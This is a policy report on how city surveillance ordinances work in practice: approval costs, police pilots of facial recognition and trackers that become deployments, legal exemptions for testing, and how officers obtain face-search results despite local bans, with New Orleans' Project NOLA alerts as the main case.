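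Restore the Fourth campaigned for both cities' ordinances, so it has an interest in showing that they work. Still, it is plausible that, as the group says, some departments would rather give up a tool than go through the approval process. The councillors' objections also seem to have mattered in Somerville. In Cambridge there was no formal request to count, and similar cases could be common without appearing in any city's figures.

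A department may withdraw its request for a useful tool to avoid the approval process. The ordinance has then had an effect, but the council would not necessarily have been right to refuse the tool.

Councils can also refuse a tool without a surveillance ordinance. By 22 October 2026, the Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm suing two cities over plate readers, had listed 284 local governments that had moved away from the technology. The list excludes those that had only paused their cameras or changed suppliers. About 26 jurisdictions have surveillance ordinances, so more than 250 of those listed must have acted without one.

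It is hard to tell how many refusals and withdrawals an ordinance causes, because some happen without one. Austin's park trailers came off the agenda twice before the city had its new law, because residents had heard about the contract and objected. The ordinance guarantees that residents will hear about such a contract, have an impact report to read, and get several weeks to respond. To measure the effect, a researcher would need to compare similar cities with and without such a law and include the requests that police drop.

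### Cost and staff time

Someone in each department has to write the reports and attend the meetings. In June 2022, San Diego's council was about to take its final vote on an ordinance modelled largely on Oakland's and wanted to know what the law would cost. *Fiscal Impacts Associated with Proposed Surveillance Ordinance* (2022), from the San Diego Office of the Independent Budget Analyst, started with a list of about 400 technologies that departments thought the law might cover.

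More than half of the technologies belonged to the police, and the City Attorney's office had 50 to 60. The analyst thought each department might ask for one or two extra staff at $100,000 to $150,000 per position, or $200,000 to $600,000 a year in total. The city had already budgeted $162,000 for a manager to oversee compliance. Most other departments listed fewer than ten technologies and could probably manage with the staff they had.

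The analyst could not estimate the total cost. The city might need consultants to study whether a tool affected some groups more than others. Residents could sue over violations and recover damages and legal fees. If the council rejected a security camera system, the city might have to pay for guards instead.

The timetable was a bigger problem than the salaries. The draft gave departments one year to get approval for everything they already used. For each tool, staff had to write two documents, hold a meeting in every council district where the city would use it, and go before a privacy board and then the council. To meet the deadline for 400 tools, the council would have had to approve more than 30 a month. The draft also set a minimum pace of one submission a month, but at that rate the work would have taken 33 years.

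The real number was smaller, because the list had not been checked and contained duplicates and everyday products such as Zoom, Microsoft Teams and internet search engines. The everyday products were included partly because the definition covered any software that could collect or share information associated with an individual. Cambridge's surveillance reports similarly included a motor vehicle registry website and TweetDeck, a program for reading Twitter.

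The analyst suggested holding citywide meetings instead of separate ones in each district, combining annual reports, and exempting tools that the council or privacy board judged harmless from annual reporting. These changes would save time while keeping the vote on police tools. San Diego's council also exempted police officers on federal task forces from the law altogether. In December 2025, more than three years after the analyst's report, the council was still voting on use policies for police technology, and the longest arguments were about licence plate readers and smart streetlights.

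## When is a test already a deployment?

In October 2024 San Francisco's police ordered a pilot of StarChase, a device that fires a GPS tracker onto a car so officers can follow it without a chase. They could use it on real suspects more than 17 months before the Board of Supervisors approved a policy for it. In 2019 a German research institute tested four face-matching programs on millions of photographs from the federal police, but only to compare the programs' accuracy. Both trials used real people's data, but the German one didn't give officers results to act on, as San Francisco's did.

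### Why laws exempt tests

Lawmakers exempt research and testing because they can't judge a tool that nobody has tried. A supplier may have measured accuracy in conditions quite unlike those the police will work in. France's official review of video-analysis software, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), found that results differed between set-up and the real environment. In Edmonton, Canada, police wanted to know how well face-matching cameras would work in early darkness and winter cold, conditions that a laboratory can only partly imitate.

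The same reasoning makes the exemption easy to stretch. An agency learns more from a trial the closer it gets to ordinary work, with real cameras, real watch lists and working officers, until eventually the trial and ordinary work are the same. Total Information Awareness had reached that point on paper, since it planned to solve real problems for real users. The agency running a trial usually also decides whether to call it a test or a deployment.

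Strict limits on testing also have a drawback. French law allowed the video software only for protecting large events, so operators couldn't adjust it on site before an event. The French committee thought this contributed to the difficulties in the first tests.

### Five checks

Five questions help to distinguish a test from a deployment, whatever the agency calls it:

1. **Does the system use real people's data?** An agency can often use artificial records or volunteers instead.
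2. **Does the output reach anyone who can act on it?** If an officer can stop, search or investigate someone because of a result, the system is part of police work.
3. **Is there an end date?** Without one, the agency can continue the trial for as long as it likes.
4. **Did the agency define success in advance?** Otherwise it can choose the measure that makes the tool look best.
5. **Is the system off while someone judges the results?** If it keeps running, a decision against it means taking away a tool that officers already rely on.

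The question about output matters most, because it determines whether the system can affect people. The end date, the definition of success and the pause show whether lawmakers still have a real chance to refuse. Testing on real data can also infringe people's privacy rights even if the agency never acts on the results, as the Secure Flight tests showed.

### Germany: three million people in a software test

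The Bundeskriminalamt (BKA), Germany's federal criminal police office, set up a project group in 2016 to look for better face-matching software. The BKA explained in heise online's *BKA on software tests with millions of police photos* that American test results had suggested stronger algorithms than its own were available. It copied 4.8 million images from the central police information system and gave them to the Fraunhofer Institute for Computer Graphics Research.

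*Evaluierungsbericht IGD-EB-2019-01*, Fraunhofer IGD's report to the BKA dated 20 December 2019, compares four commercial products. Each searched the same collection of frontal portraits, showing about 3 million people, and returned a list of 100 candidates. In real casework, a forensic expert would check such a list.

This looks like a genuine test because it had a clear measure, recognition accuracy, and ended with a report about software rather than leads about suspects. But the people in the photographs had not volunteered. In *Datenschutz beim Bundeskriminalamt (BKA)*, a 2023 letter to a member of the public, Germany's data protection commissioner (BfDI) called using personal data to test software problematic and said it lacked a legal basis. The commissioner pointed out that face images used to identify people are a specially protected category of data.

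The BKA maintains that data protection law allowed the test. It also argues that good software helps avoid errors, which benefits innocent people as well as the police. Janik Besendorf, an IT security professional, has sued the BKA and Fraunhofer in Wiesbaden with support from the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges German police misusing facial recognition images for system tests*.

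German authorities used volunteers in an earlier trial of live facial recognition at Berlin's Südkreuz station. A government answer to the Bundestag, *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz*, says that the participants had consented and that the software compared faces with a test database. For the second six months, the testers replaced the reference photographs with stills from the station's cameras to imitate poor-quality photos of wanted people.

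A test with volunteers could not have answered every question the BKA had. The more faces a database contains, the more likely it is to include a stranger who resembles the person in the search. A test with a small group can't show how often that happens among 3 million people. This is a reason to pass a law that permits tests at that scale under safeguards, but it doesn't replace the legal basis that the commissioner found missing.

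### Orlando: looking for volunteers on public streets

Orlando's police began testing Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis service, in December 2017. The software searched live video for the faces of a handful of volunteer officers. In May 2018 the police chief, John Mina, acknowledged that some of the cameras were on downtown streets and others were inside police headquarters.

The system therefore processed the faces of passers-by who had not consented. But it could only match faces to those of the volunteers, so a false match would have misidentified a stranger as a police officer, which would not have been grounds for an arrest.

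The first phase ended in June 2018 and a second began that October. Orlando gave up in July 2019, saying it could not spare the resources to get the system working. The city kept the test separate from police work but learned little about whether the technology would have helped.

### Edmonton: matches that officers didn't see

In early December 2025, about 50 Edmonton officers started wearing Axon body cameras with facial recognition. The software compared faces with two watch lists, according to the Associated Press' *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*. One list had 6,341 people with a police warning such as "armed and dangerous" or "escape risk", and the other had 724 people wanted on at least one serious criminal warrant.

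Police limited the trial to daylight and planned to end it that month. The software was meant to search only when an officer was investigating something or answering a call, not when an officer was walking through a crowd. Officers received no alerts. Colleagues trained in facial recognition reviewed possible matches later at the station.

Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, called the project "early-stage field research". The delay in reviewing matches supports that description, because officers on the street never saw the matches and so couldn't detain anyone based on them. But the reviewers were police too, and it is unclear what they were supposed to do if they recognised one of the 724 wanted people.

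The evidence on the other checks is mixed. Kurt Martin, an acting superintendent, said the success of the proof of concept would depend partly on lighting and temperature, but he gave no accuracy threshold. A fault then stopped the matching for a week, and police asked for three more weeks in January. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* could not establish whether they got the extra time. Ben Henderson, who chairs the Edmonton Police Commission, expected the police to report on the trial before taking any further action.

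Edmonton police and Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, disagreed about whether a pilot needed approval. McLeod's office received the privacy impact assessment on 2 December, the day the police announced their facial recognition trial. The police argued that the regulations required them only to submit an assessment, not to wait for a response. "There is no exception in the act for pilots," McLeod told the CBC, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. She warned that the trial might end before her office finished its review.

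The police commission had looked at the project in September 2025 and not objected, because it was only a proof of concept. Calling the project a test therefore made approval easier, even though McLeod said the privacy law had no such category. Kate Robertson of the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, a technology research group, argued that the trial had no legal basis, which Henderson disputed.

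Barry Friedman, a law professor who once chaired Axon's ethics board, told the Associated Press that "a pilot is a great idea," but he wanted transparency, rigorous scientific testing and a debate among local legislators first.

### Clearview's free trials

Clearview AI promoted its face search by offering individual officers free trials, which lasted 30 days according to a 2020 New York Times report. A free account doesn't produce the contract and budget item that a council may notice in an ordinary purchase, so a police chief might not know about it.

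This had already happened in Edmonton. In February 2020, Alberta's previous privacy commissioner, Jill Clayton, said that some city police employees had used Clearview AI's facial recognition. *Commissioner Comments on Edmonton Police Service’s Use of Clearview AI’s Facial Recognition* (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, 2020) records that her office learned of the use only after a data breach affected the company's client list. She said the police had not been forthcoming.

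A search from a trial account affects the person in the photograph in the same way as a search from a paid one, because the officer gets possible names and can follow them up that afternoon. The 30-day limit applied only to free access, since the trial was meant to persuade the department to pay for continued use. A department could have made the trial a proper test by using closed cases with known answers and recording the errors, but a free account did not require it to do so.

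### San Francisco: a pilot that continues by default

Proposition E lets San Francisco's police use a new tool before they submit a policy to the board. A member of the mayor's staff described this to the supervisors as "a one-year pilot period to experiment", according to Reason's *Proposition E Would Make It Easier for Police To Surveil San Francisco*. The clause, reproduced in the San Francisco Department of Elections' *Proposition E* (2024), doesn't mention a pilot or an experiment. It doesn't limit how many officers may use the tool, and it doesn't require officers to record results or the department to define success.

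The San Francisco City Attorney's *Implementation of Proposition E* (2024) advised that the police may use a technology for at least a year before the Board of Supervisors may disapprove it, so the board cannot stop a trial during that time even if it is going badly. In a post quoted by San Francisco Attorney Magazine, Matthew Guariglia of EFF wrote that this "gutted" the city's 2019 surveillance ordinance.

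For the GPS trackers, for example, the city's privacy advisory board held hearings on the proposed policy in June and July 2024, and its technology committee recommended the policy in September. The police ordered the pilot on 22 October, with rules on training, deployment and reporting after each use. The board gave final approval on 7 April 2026 by 9 votes to 1.

Experts and the public could examine the policy before the pilot started, so the police did not avoid review. The policy also requires officers to stop tracking once they have caught the suspect. But the review came too early for reviewers to learn anything from the pilot. The approving ordinance, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Police Surveillance Technology Policy for Electronic Location Tracking Devices* (2026), finds that the benefits outweigh the costs without giving any results from the pilot.

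The vote also mattered less than it would have before Proposition E. If the supervisors had voted the ordinance down, the police could have kept using the trackers. To stop them, the board would have had to pass a different ordinance disapproving the policy.

Drones faced even less review, because Proposition E exempts them from the surveillance ordinance. The San Francisco Police Department's *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Proposed Law Enforcement Equipment Use Policy* describes the first six drones as a pilot program and lists 22 for a second phase that could begin the same year. The pilot became a routine service without the board having to decide whether it had succeeded. *A look at SFPD's new drone program* (Melendez and Myers, 2026) reports that police flew dozens of missions a month in mid-2024 and more than 600 in February 2026.

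### France: an experiment with a law of its own

Several French cities, including Nice and Marseille, bought video-analysis software before any law clearly allowed it. In July 2022 the national data protection authority, the CNIL, in effect rejected a general exception for tests. It concluded that police use of such software in public places needed a specific law, even if the use was temporary and limited to certain events.

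Parliament passed that law on 12 April 2023, ahead of the Paris Olympics. Article 10 allowed software to examine live video at major sporting, recreational and cultural events and on the transport serving them, until 31 March 2025. The software looked for situations listed in advance, such as an intrusion or an abandoned bag, and alerted an operator. It could not use facial recognition, and an alert alone could not justify a decision about a person.

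The trial was also a deployment, because operators could send police or rescue staff in response to an alert. Renaissance Numérique (2023), a French think tank, called it a "pseudo-expérimentation". The end date, more than six months after the Paralympics, suggests the government was interested in more than the Games.

The law did require a serious evaluation. The evaluation committee included independent members, among them two deputies and two senators, and representatives of the police and transport companies. An October 2023 decree required the committee to study technical performance, operational effects, and the impact on security, civil liberties and public opinion.

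The evaluation lagged behind the trial. Paris police first tried the software at a Depeche Mode concert on 3 March 2024, but the evaluation committee did not settle its detailed indicators, such as the number of false alerts and resulting interventions, until 25 July, the day before the Olympic opening ceremony. Police also failed to tell the committee in time about a few Olympic sites, including Versailles. The law required the committee's report three months before the trial ended, so it couldn't cover the last tests.

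The committee found that the software generally worked well for detecting intrusions, the flow of people and crowd density. Results were uneven for abandoned objects and guns, and very poor for fires and people who had fallen. Alerts led to few interventions. The software was less useful during the Olympics than at ordinary events, because so many police and security staff were already on the ground. The committee judged its operational value "limited but real" and found no violation of civil liberties in its design or use, but said the public had not been told enough.

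The committee left politicians to decide whether to end, extend or keep the system. The Sénat concluded that the results were too limited to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. It saw arguments for an extension, including unanimous support from the organisations that had used the software. The Assemblée nationale also concluded in a report that it was too early to judge, and favoured more time.

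This is a reasonable reading of thin evidence, but it gives agencies an incentive to delay and plan poorly. If an inconclusive trial leads to another trial, an agency can keep using a tool for years without showing that it works.

Parliament voted to extend the experiment to 2027, but in April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck out the extension because it was not sufficiently related to the rest of the transport security bill. By then the original permission had expired. The government proposed the experiment again in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. In the Assemblée nationale's law committee, a member said that when the experiment ended in 2028, lawmakers would have to pass a new law or, if the technology had not proved useful, give it up.

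### Where the line held

| Case | Real people's data? | Output to people who could act? | End date? | Success defined first? | Off while judged? | Did the line hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2019 | Yes, about 3 million people | No sign of it | Ended with a report | Accuracy measure, no known pass mark | Ran on copied images | Yes |
| Orlando, 2017–19 | Volunteers as targets, passers-by on camera | Only sightings of volunteers | Yes, with a second phase | Unclear | Gap between phases | Yes |
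| Edmonton, from December 2025 | Yes | Only to reviewers, later | Yes, with an extension requested | No known threshold | Report expected before further action | Yes, on current evidence |
| Clearview free trials | Yes | Yes | Only for free access | Not required | Not required | No |
| San Francisco trackers, 2024–26 | Yes | Yes | No | Not required | No | No |
| France, 2024–25 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Topics yes, indicators too late | Not during the evaluation | No |

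Three of the six trials were in effect deployments. The Clearview, San Francisco and French trials gave results to people who could respond at once, and in San Francisco and France that was part of the purpose. In Germany, Orlando and Edmonton, the agencies set up the trials so that officers on the street could not act on a match.

When a test is really a deployment, the agency hasn't necessarily broken the law. San Francisco's voters and France's parliament had both approved operational use in advance, though France's law was much stricter, with a fixed end date and a list of permitted uses. A genuine test can also be unlawful, as the German commissioner's finding suggests. Of these examples, only the Clearview trials let officers use a tool on real cases without any public body necessarily knowing.

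### Which tests do the rules allow?

US federal agencies have a written exemption for pilots in memorandum M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The memorandum sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system and assess its impact before deployment, then monitor it, train its operators, and offer affected people human review and appeals where appropriate.

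A pilot is exempt from these practices if it meets four conditions:

- It is limited in scale and duration.
- The agency's chief AI officer has certified that it may go ahead, and the agency keeps a central record of the certification.
- People who may interact with the system can opt in or out "when possible", with enough notice to make an informed choice.
- The agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

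The exemption makes sense because an agency may need a pilot to get the evidence for a full impact assessment. But the memorandum doesn't limit a pilot's size or length, or require the agency to define success or keep the results away from staff who make decisions. An opt-out is also of little use to someone the police are looking for, and the official who certifies the pilot works for the agency that wants it.

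The pilot exemption is easier to obtain than a waiver, the other way to avoid a minimum practice. For a waiver, the chief AI officer must determine in writing that the practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days, publish a summary and review the waiver every year. The memorandum doesn't impose these duties on pilots.

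Its separate exemption for research is narrower. It covers basic and applied research unless the purpose is to develop particular AI applications for the agency to use, so an agency can't avoid the rules by labeling product development as research.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, distinguishes more firmly between laboratory and real-world testing. It exempts AI built solely for scientific research. It also exempts testing before a system goes on the market or into service, unless that testing takes place in real-world conditions.

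Article 60 of the Act sets conditions for testing high-risk systems, which include many police tools, outside a supervised "sandbox". The developer must send a national regulator a plan covering the test's objectives, methods, population and duration. The test needs the regulator's approval, but 30 days without a response counts as approval unless national law rules that out. A test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more.

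Participants normally have to give informed consent. Police can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. In that case, neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people involved, and the tester must delete their data afterwards. An arrest based on a test match would presumably breach that condition. Calling something a test doesn't lift the Act's bans, including its restrictions on live facial recognition.

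| Rule | Who allows the test? | How long can it last? | What protects the people involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Flight rider, 2005 act | Congress, in the rider | Until GAO reports on ten conditions | No action against passengers except on a watch-list match |
| Colorado's research exemption | The agency, within the statute | Research only | No effect on legal or similarly significant decisions |
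| French law of 2023 | The prefect, for each event | Until 31 March 2025 | No facial recognition, and a human decides |
| Proposition E, 2024 | The police | A year before submitting a policy, then until the board disapproves | No protection specific to tests |
| M-25-21, 2025 | The agency's chief AI officer | A "limited" time | Opting in or out when possible |
| EU AI Act, Article 60 | A national regulator | Six months, extendable once | Consent, or no negative effect in police tests |

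Colorado's exemption and the AI Act's condition for police tests come closest to the check on output, because both depend on what happens to the people whose data the system processes. The AI Act also requires a statement of objectives in advance. Only the Secure Flight rider required a judgment from outside the agency before full operation.

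## How do police get results from tools they may not run?

After San Francisco banned facial recognition in 2019, its police asked other agencies to run at least five searches, none of which produced a match. Austin's police received results from at least 13 searches by a neighbouring force, some of which appear to have identified suspects. In New Orleans, a private camera network sent officers live facial recognition alerts for about two years, although the city allowed the technology only for limited searches after a crime.

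A city's ordinance binds only the city's own departments, so it can't stop a neighbouring police force, a state intelligence centre or a private company from running the same tool and passing on the results. The officer gets a name by email or phone, and the city signs no contract that the council might notice. This breaks the ordinance only if the ordinance covers information from the tool as well as the tool itself.

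### Favours from other agencies

Austin's council tried to prevent this with a June 2020 resolution that bars city employees from using facial recognition or "information obtained" from it, unless the city manager approves an exception for an imminent threat or danger. A Washington Post review of police documents (MacMillan, 2024) found that officers got around the rule with help from police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away, who had a contract with Clearview AI.

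Between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers emailed Leander's police at least six times to ask explicitly for a face search. In at least seven other cases, Leander's police supplied results, though it is unclear whether anyone had asked. One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and Austin officers shared his name with each other. A detective who wrote to him in December 2022 said the robbery unit had made the referral.

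Some of the results affected cases. An Austin officer replied "That's him!" to one set of photographs, and the man in them was later charged with aggravated assault. Another search pointed to a 20-year-old as a suspect in an armed robbery. He says he is innocent, while prosecutors say he has the same hand tattoo as the robber and wore the same clothes in a social media video.

Austin's police said neither the department nor city officials had authorised the searches, and began a review. The city said it had not known about the complaint, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*. Clearview prohibits customers from sharing access with other agencies, and in 2023 it said it would restrict the export of results. The Leander officer appears to have got around that by pasting images into emails.

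San Francisco's five searches became known because the city requires its police to report each year on their use of surveillance technology. Two officers had asked a fusion centre, an office where police agencies pool intelligence, to help identify suspects in robbery, assault and stabbing cases in 2020 and 2021. One of them also asked the police in neighbouring Daly City for help with a stabbing.

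San Francisco's ban also covers "any information obtained from" facial recognition, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny* (2019) explained. A police spokesman, Evan Sernoffsky, told MacMillan that the requests had violated the ordinance and that the department had not authorised them. Internal investigators examined all five, but he would not say whether the department had disciplined anyone. The city did not penalise the department.

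A 2020 case is harder to judge. San Francisco's police sent other agencies a bulletin with a photograph of a man suspected of firing a gun. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a fusion centre, ran the photograph through facial recognition and sent back a name. The police said they had not asked for the search and that several officers had already recognised the man.

The centre's director, Mike Sena, told The Markup that the centre runs a face search whenever it receives an identification request, and that the city's ban doesn't apply to it. "The worst thing I can do is hold onto a potential match," he said. Under that practice, an officer who circulates an ordinary bulletin gets a face search without asking for one.

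Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, told the Post that the city's police commonly used bulletins this way, which let them deny requesting a search. Sernoffsky called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". The gun case shows that a bulletin could produce a match, but not that officers sent it for that purpose.

### Bans that leave the route open

Other cities permit some of what San Francisco and Austin prohibited. In 2021 The Markup examined 17 bans on facial recognition and found six cities where officials said police could still get information from the technology.

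| City | What officials said police could still use |
|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | Software that other police departments produce or share |
| Boston | Facial recognition through other agencies |
| Alameda, California | FBI software, for example during a crime spree |
| Madison, Wisconsin | Facial recognition provided by businesses |
| Easthampton, Massachusetts | Evidence from other police agencies, but not from businesses |
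| Northampton, Massachusetts | Information from other agencies and from businesses |

In Pittsburgh, Councilman Ricky Burgess voted for the ban under protest. He told colleagues that the city was already using facial recognition through the state of Pennsylvania and called the bill "window dressing". A police spokesperson later told the Post that the department does not use the technology. Both statements could be true if the department doesn't count a search that someone else runs.

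Chad Marlow of the ACLU argued that Northampton's police chief had misread the city's facial recognition ban, because it forbids spending any resources on the technology, including staff time. On that reading, an officer couldn't spend work time following up a match from another agency.

There is a serious argument for letting police use results from tools they may not run. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, the FBI published photographs of rioters, and two Miami detectives searched for them with Clearview. Massachusetts' governor, Charlie Baker, said the riot showed why police needed facial recognition. A ban on outside results can also be hard to follow, because police may not know how a tip was produced. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts worried that police would ignore a law that restricted such information too tightly.

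The six cities are those where officials acknowledged that police can get outside results, not a complete list of places where this is possible. The requests from Austin and San Francisco show that stricter wording doesn't by itself stop officers from asking for such results.

### Federal and state partners

New Orleans assured residents for more than two years, including in bold on its website, that its camera program did not use facial recognition. In November 2020 the police admitted that detectives had been using the technology since at least 2018, according to *Neighborhoods Watched*, an investigation by the local news site The Lens. Detectives sent requests to Louisiana's fusion centre, part of a federally funded intelligence-sharing network, and also had access through the FBI.

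The department justified its denials by arguing that the city did not own the software. Bruce Hamilton, a former ACLU of Louisiana lawyer, called this "a distinction without a difference". Ownership does matter under a law that covers only purchases, but residents had been told that the city wouldn't use facial recognition at all.

Emails released to the ACLU showed that detectives had a formal procedure for sending these requests. Shaun Ferguson, the police superintendent at the time, said that he had not known about the department's access and that the department had no policy on it. If he really did not know, he could have sincerely denied a practice that his detectives treated as routine.

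The council banned facial recognition by 6 votes to 1 in December 2020. The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition* reports that the ordinance barred city officials from obtaining, accessing or using the technology or "information derived from" it, which appeared to end the requests to state and federal partners. But the city could still use evidence from facial recognition if neither it nor its officials had produced the evidence, requested it or known it was being produced.

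Federal agencies can also give local police a tool to run themselves. In June 2026, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) described a Department of Homeland Security document that outlined plans to give local officers the facial recognition technology that federal immigration agents use. A city that controls only purchases would have nothing to vote on. A ban on use should still apply, because the local officer would be running the search.

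Cities also hold information that federal agencies want. *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech* (French, 2025) describes how Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has aggressively sought sensitive data from police and other city departments, including where local officials were reluctant. Disputes over licence plate readers are partly about this kind of access. A council may approve cameras for finding stolen cars without deciding whether another agency can use them to find immigrants.

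### Project NOLA's live alerts

New Orleans' ban lasted about a year and a half. In July 2022, during a surge in violent crime, the council voted 4–2 to let police request facial recognition when investigating violent crimes, Myers reported in The Times-Picayune. The ACLU of Louisiana objected that the police and the ordinance's sponsors had admitted there was no evidence it would reduce violence.

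A second ordinance, passed two weeks later, required police to report their requests and any arrests to the council every quarter. An earlier draft would also have required a judge's approval for each request. The council removed this requirement after judges said they did not understand the technology well enough, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022). Police were still sending their requests to the state's fusion centre.

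That same year, a nonprofit called Project NOLA added live facial recognition to its own cameras. Bryan Lagarde, a former New Orleans police officer, founded the group in 2009. It has more than 5,000 cameras on homes, bars, churches and other private property, and the owners pay fees to connect them. About 200 can recognise faces, mostly in and around the French Quarter.

The software compares passers-by with "hot lists" of about 250 people, according to NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025). Some are wanted by federal, state or local agencies, and Lagarde tracks others on his own initiative because he believes they are involved in serious crime. On busy days the software finds hundreds of matches.

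From early 2023, the system sent matches directly to an app on officers' phones. At least 34 arrests followed, and the police reported none of them to the council, as Biometric Update noted. The quarterly reports were meant to show councillors how the police used their new permission, but they omitted the city's most powerful use of the technology.

Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick suspended the alerts in April 2025, when The Washington Post was already asking about the system. ALT 92.3 reported that she told a local television station she had discovered some officers had downloaded the app. The Post published its investigation in May. According to eWeek, police opened a review of how many officers had used the alerts, how many people they had arrested and how often the matches were wrong.

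#### Did the alerts break the law?

Rafael Goyeneche of the Metropolitan Crime Commission, a local watchdog group, argued that "technically, no law was broken". In *Face value* (Schirm, 2025), he pointed to a provision that lets police use facial recognition results if they neither requested the results nor controlled the system. Lagarde said the district attorney, the independent police monitor and police leaders had reviewed the arrangement and found nothing wrong.

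The exception does not seem to fit the alerts well. Its 2020 wording excluded evidence generated with the knowledge of any city official, and an officer who installs an app to receive matches knows where they come from. The 2022 rules also prohibited live alerts. Kirkpatrick herself concluded that the arrangement might violate the ordinance, and the ACLU and EPIC say it did. No court appears to have decided the question.

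#### Kirkpatrick's case for the alerts

Kirkpatrick wanted the council to change the law so that the alerts could resume. She asked how an alert differed from a 911 call by someone who has seen a wanted person. She also cited the escape of ten prisoners from the city's jail on 16 May 2025, after which Project NOLA's cameras helped find escapees in the French Quarter.

The city's ordinance did not bind State Police or federal agencies, so they were still receiving the alerts. A state trooper in the French Quarter could respond to a match that a city officer there wasn't allowed to receive. Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash* reports that Kirkpatrick called this a "double standard".

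Kirkpatrick, however, preferred a system run by the city to depending on Lagarde, and told NPR that "you cannot control your privacy concerns through private enterprise". She supported limiting the technology to criminal investigations and missing persons, and barring arrests based on a match alone.

The emergency examples show that the system can find people, but they don't show how often it is wrong. In Schirm's test, Lagarde loaded his own face into the system and walked around the French Quarter, and cameras flagged him 74 times in 90 minutes. That measures how well the system follows someone on the list, but the important figure for everyone else is how often it mistakes a stranger for a suspect. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology pointed out that no public log recorded wrong matches or wrongful arrests.

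#### The ACLU's case against them

The ACLU objects to both the technology and the arrangement. Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, describes a system that can send an instant alert when anyone on a watch list appears and lets operators search stored video for a person's appearances. Project NOLA says it keeps recordings for 30 days, which is long enough to reveal a lot about how someone lives.

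The arrangement also kept the system outside the usual checks. Project NOLA had no contract with the police, and public records laws don't cover it as they would a city department. The people arrested were not told that facial recognition had played a part. Matthew Wollenweber, a security engineer who obtained thousands of pages of police records, told Stanley that there was no process or audit for adding people to the hot lists. He said staff had sometimes found a suspected gang member's associates on social media and added their pictures.

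Lagarde replies that his system is more accountable than a city-run one would be, because the people who host the cameras can unplug them. He also says he requires a case number for every police request. But hosts can only withdraw their own cameras, and residents who walk past those cameras can't vote on the hot list or vote Lagarde out.

#### A proposal to make the alerts legal

Councillors Eugene Green and Oliver Thomas proposed an ordinance that would have made New Orleans the first American city with a formal live facial recognition program. Police could have used it to look for missing people and to investigate 49 types of crime, from murder to purse snatching. They could have run their own system or signed a contract with a group such as Project NOLA, which would then have had to follow the city's rules.

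The proposal required a supervisor to approve each use and quarterly reports to name the officer and the database. It also banned use for immigration enforcement, but that ban became less credible on 1 August 2025, when a Louisiana law made it a crime for local officials to refuse ICE's requests for cooperation. Councilman JP Morrell said he would vote no because officers might have to choose between breaking the city's ordinance and going to jail.

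Green was not worried and said he trusted the police and the existing oversight. At the time, a court-supervised reform agreement restricted the department's work with ICE, but the city was trying to end the agreement. Lagarde argued that keeping the system private would protect immigrants because he would refuse to search for them. The ACLU of Louisiana replied that ICE could subpoena his data.

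After several postponements, Thomas withdrew the ordinance in August 2025. His mayoral campaign said the ordinance needed "further study on impacts", including the new state law, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*.

#### What the suspension stopped

The police's relationship with Project NOLA continued after the suspension. The nonprofit cut off officers' remote access to its cameras in September 2025, after the department released homicide footage to a television production company. Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended* reported that the nonprofit restored access after a meeting with Kirkpatrick on 4 November but left the live face alerts off.

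Emails from that month show officers still sending photographs to Lagarde so his system could locate suspects. Wollenweber filed a complaint, but the department dismissed it, saying such requests were not a "use" of facial recognition. Stanley called that answer ludicrous. The department's reasoning is hard to reconcile with the 2022 ordinances, which regulated police requests for searches that the state's fusion centre ran.

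Lagarde also told NPR in December 2025 that he still sent the police "unsolicited" tips when his cameras spotted people they were looking for. He keeps track of whom the department wants, so officers may not need to ask for a search. A rule against requesting searches therefore does little unless the law also restricts what officers may do with the results.

The New Orleans Police Department's *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, an undated draft policy, would deal with some of this. It allows access only through trained police investigators or outside bodies with a written agreement, and requires officers to log requests made through outside bodies. The policy would give the council a much better record, but only if the department counted emailing a photograph to Lagarde as a request.

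By late April 2026 the council had not legalised the live alerts, and there is no sign that it has since. Project NOLA's network was still operating in August, according to Current Affairs' *“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*. The council has been more active on other technology. In August it required quarterly public reports on police drones (*New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands*, 2026). *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police* (Ludwig, 2026) reported that New Orleans refused in September to join a $300 million federal grant program for high-tech policing.

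### Purchased data

Police can also buy information that they would have trouble collecting themselves. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told NPR that police have bought dossiers on potential suspects from data brokers, and he compared this with the New Orleans arrangement. In both cases, a private body collects the information and may not face the legal limits that apply to the police.

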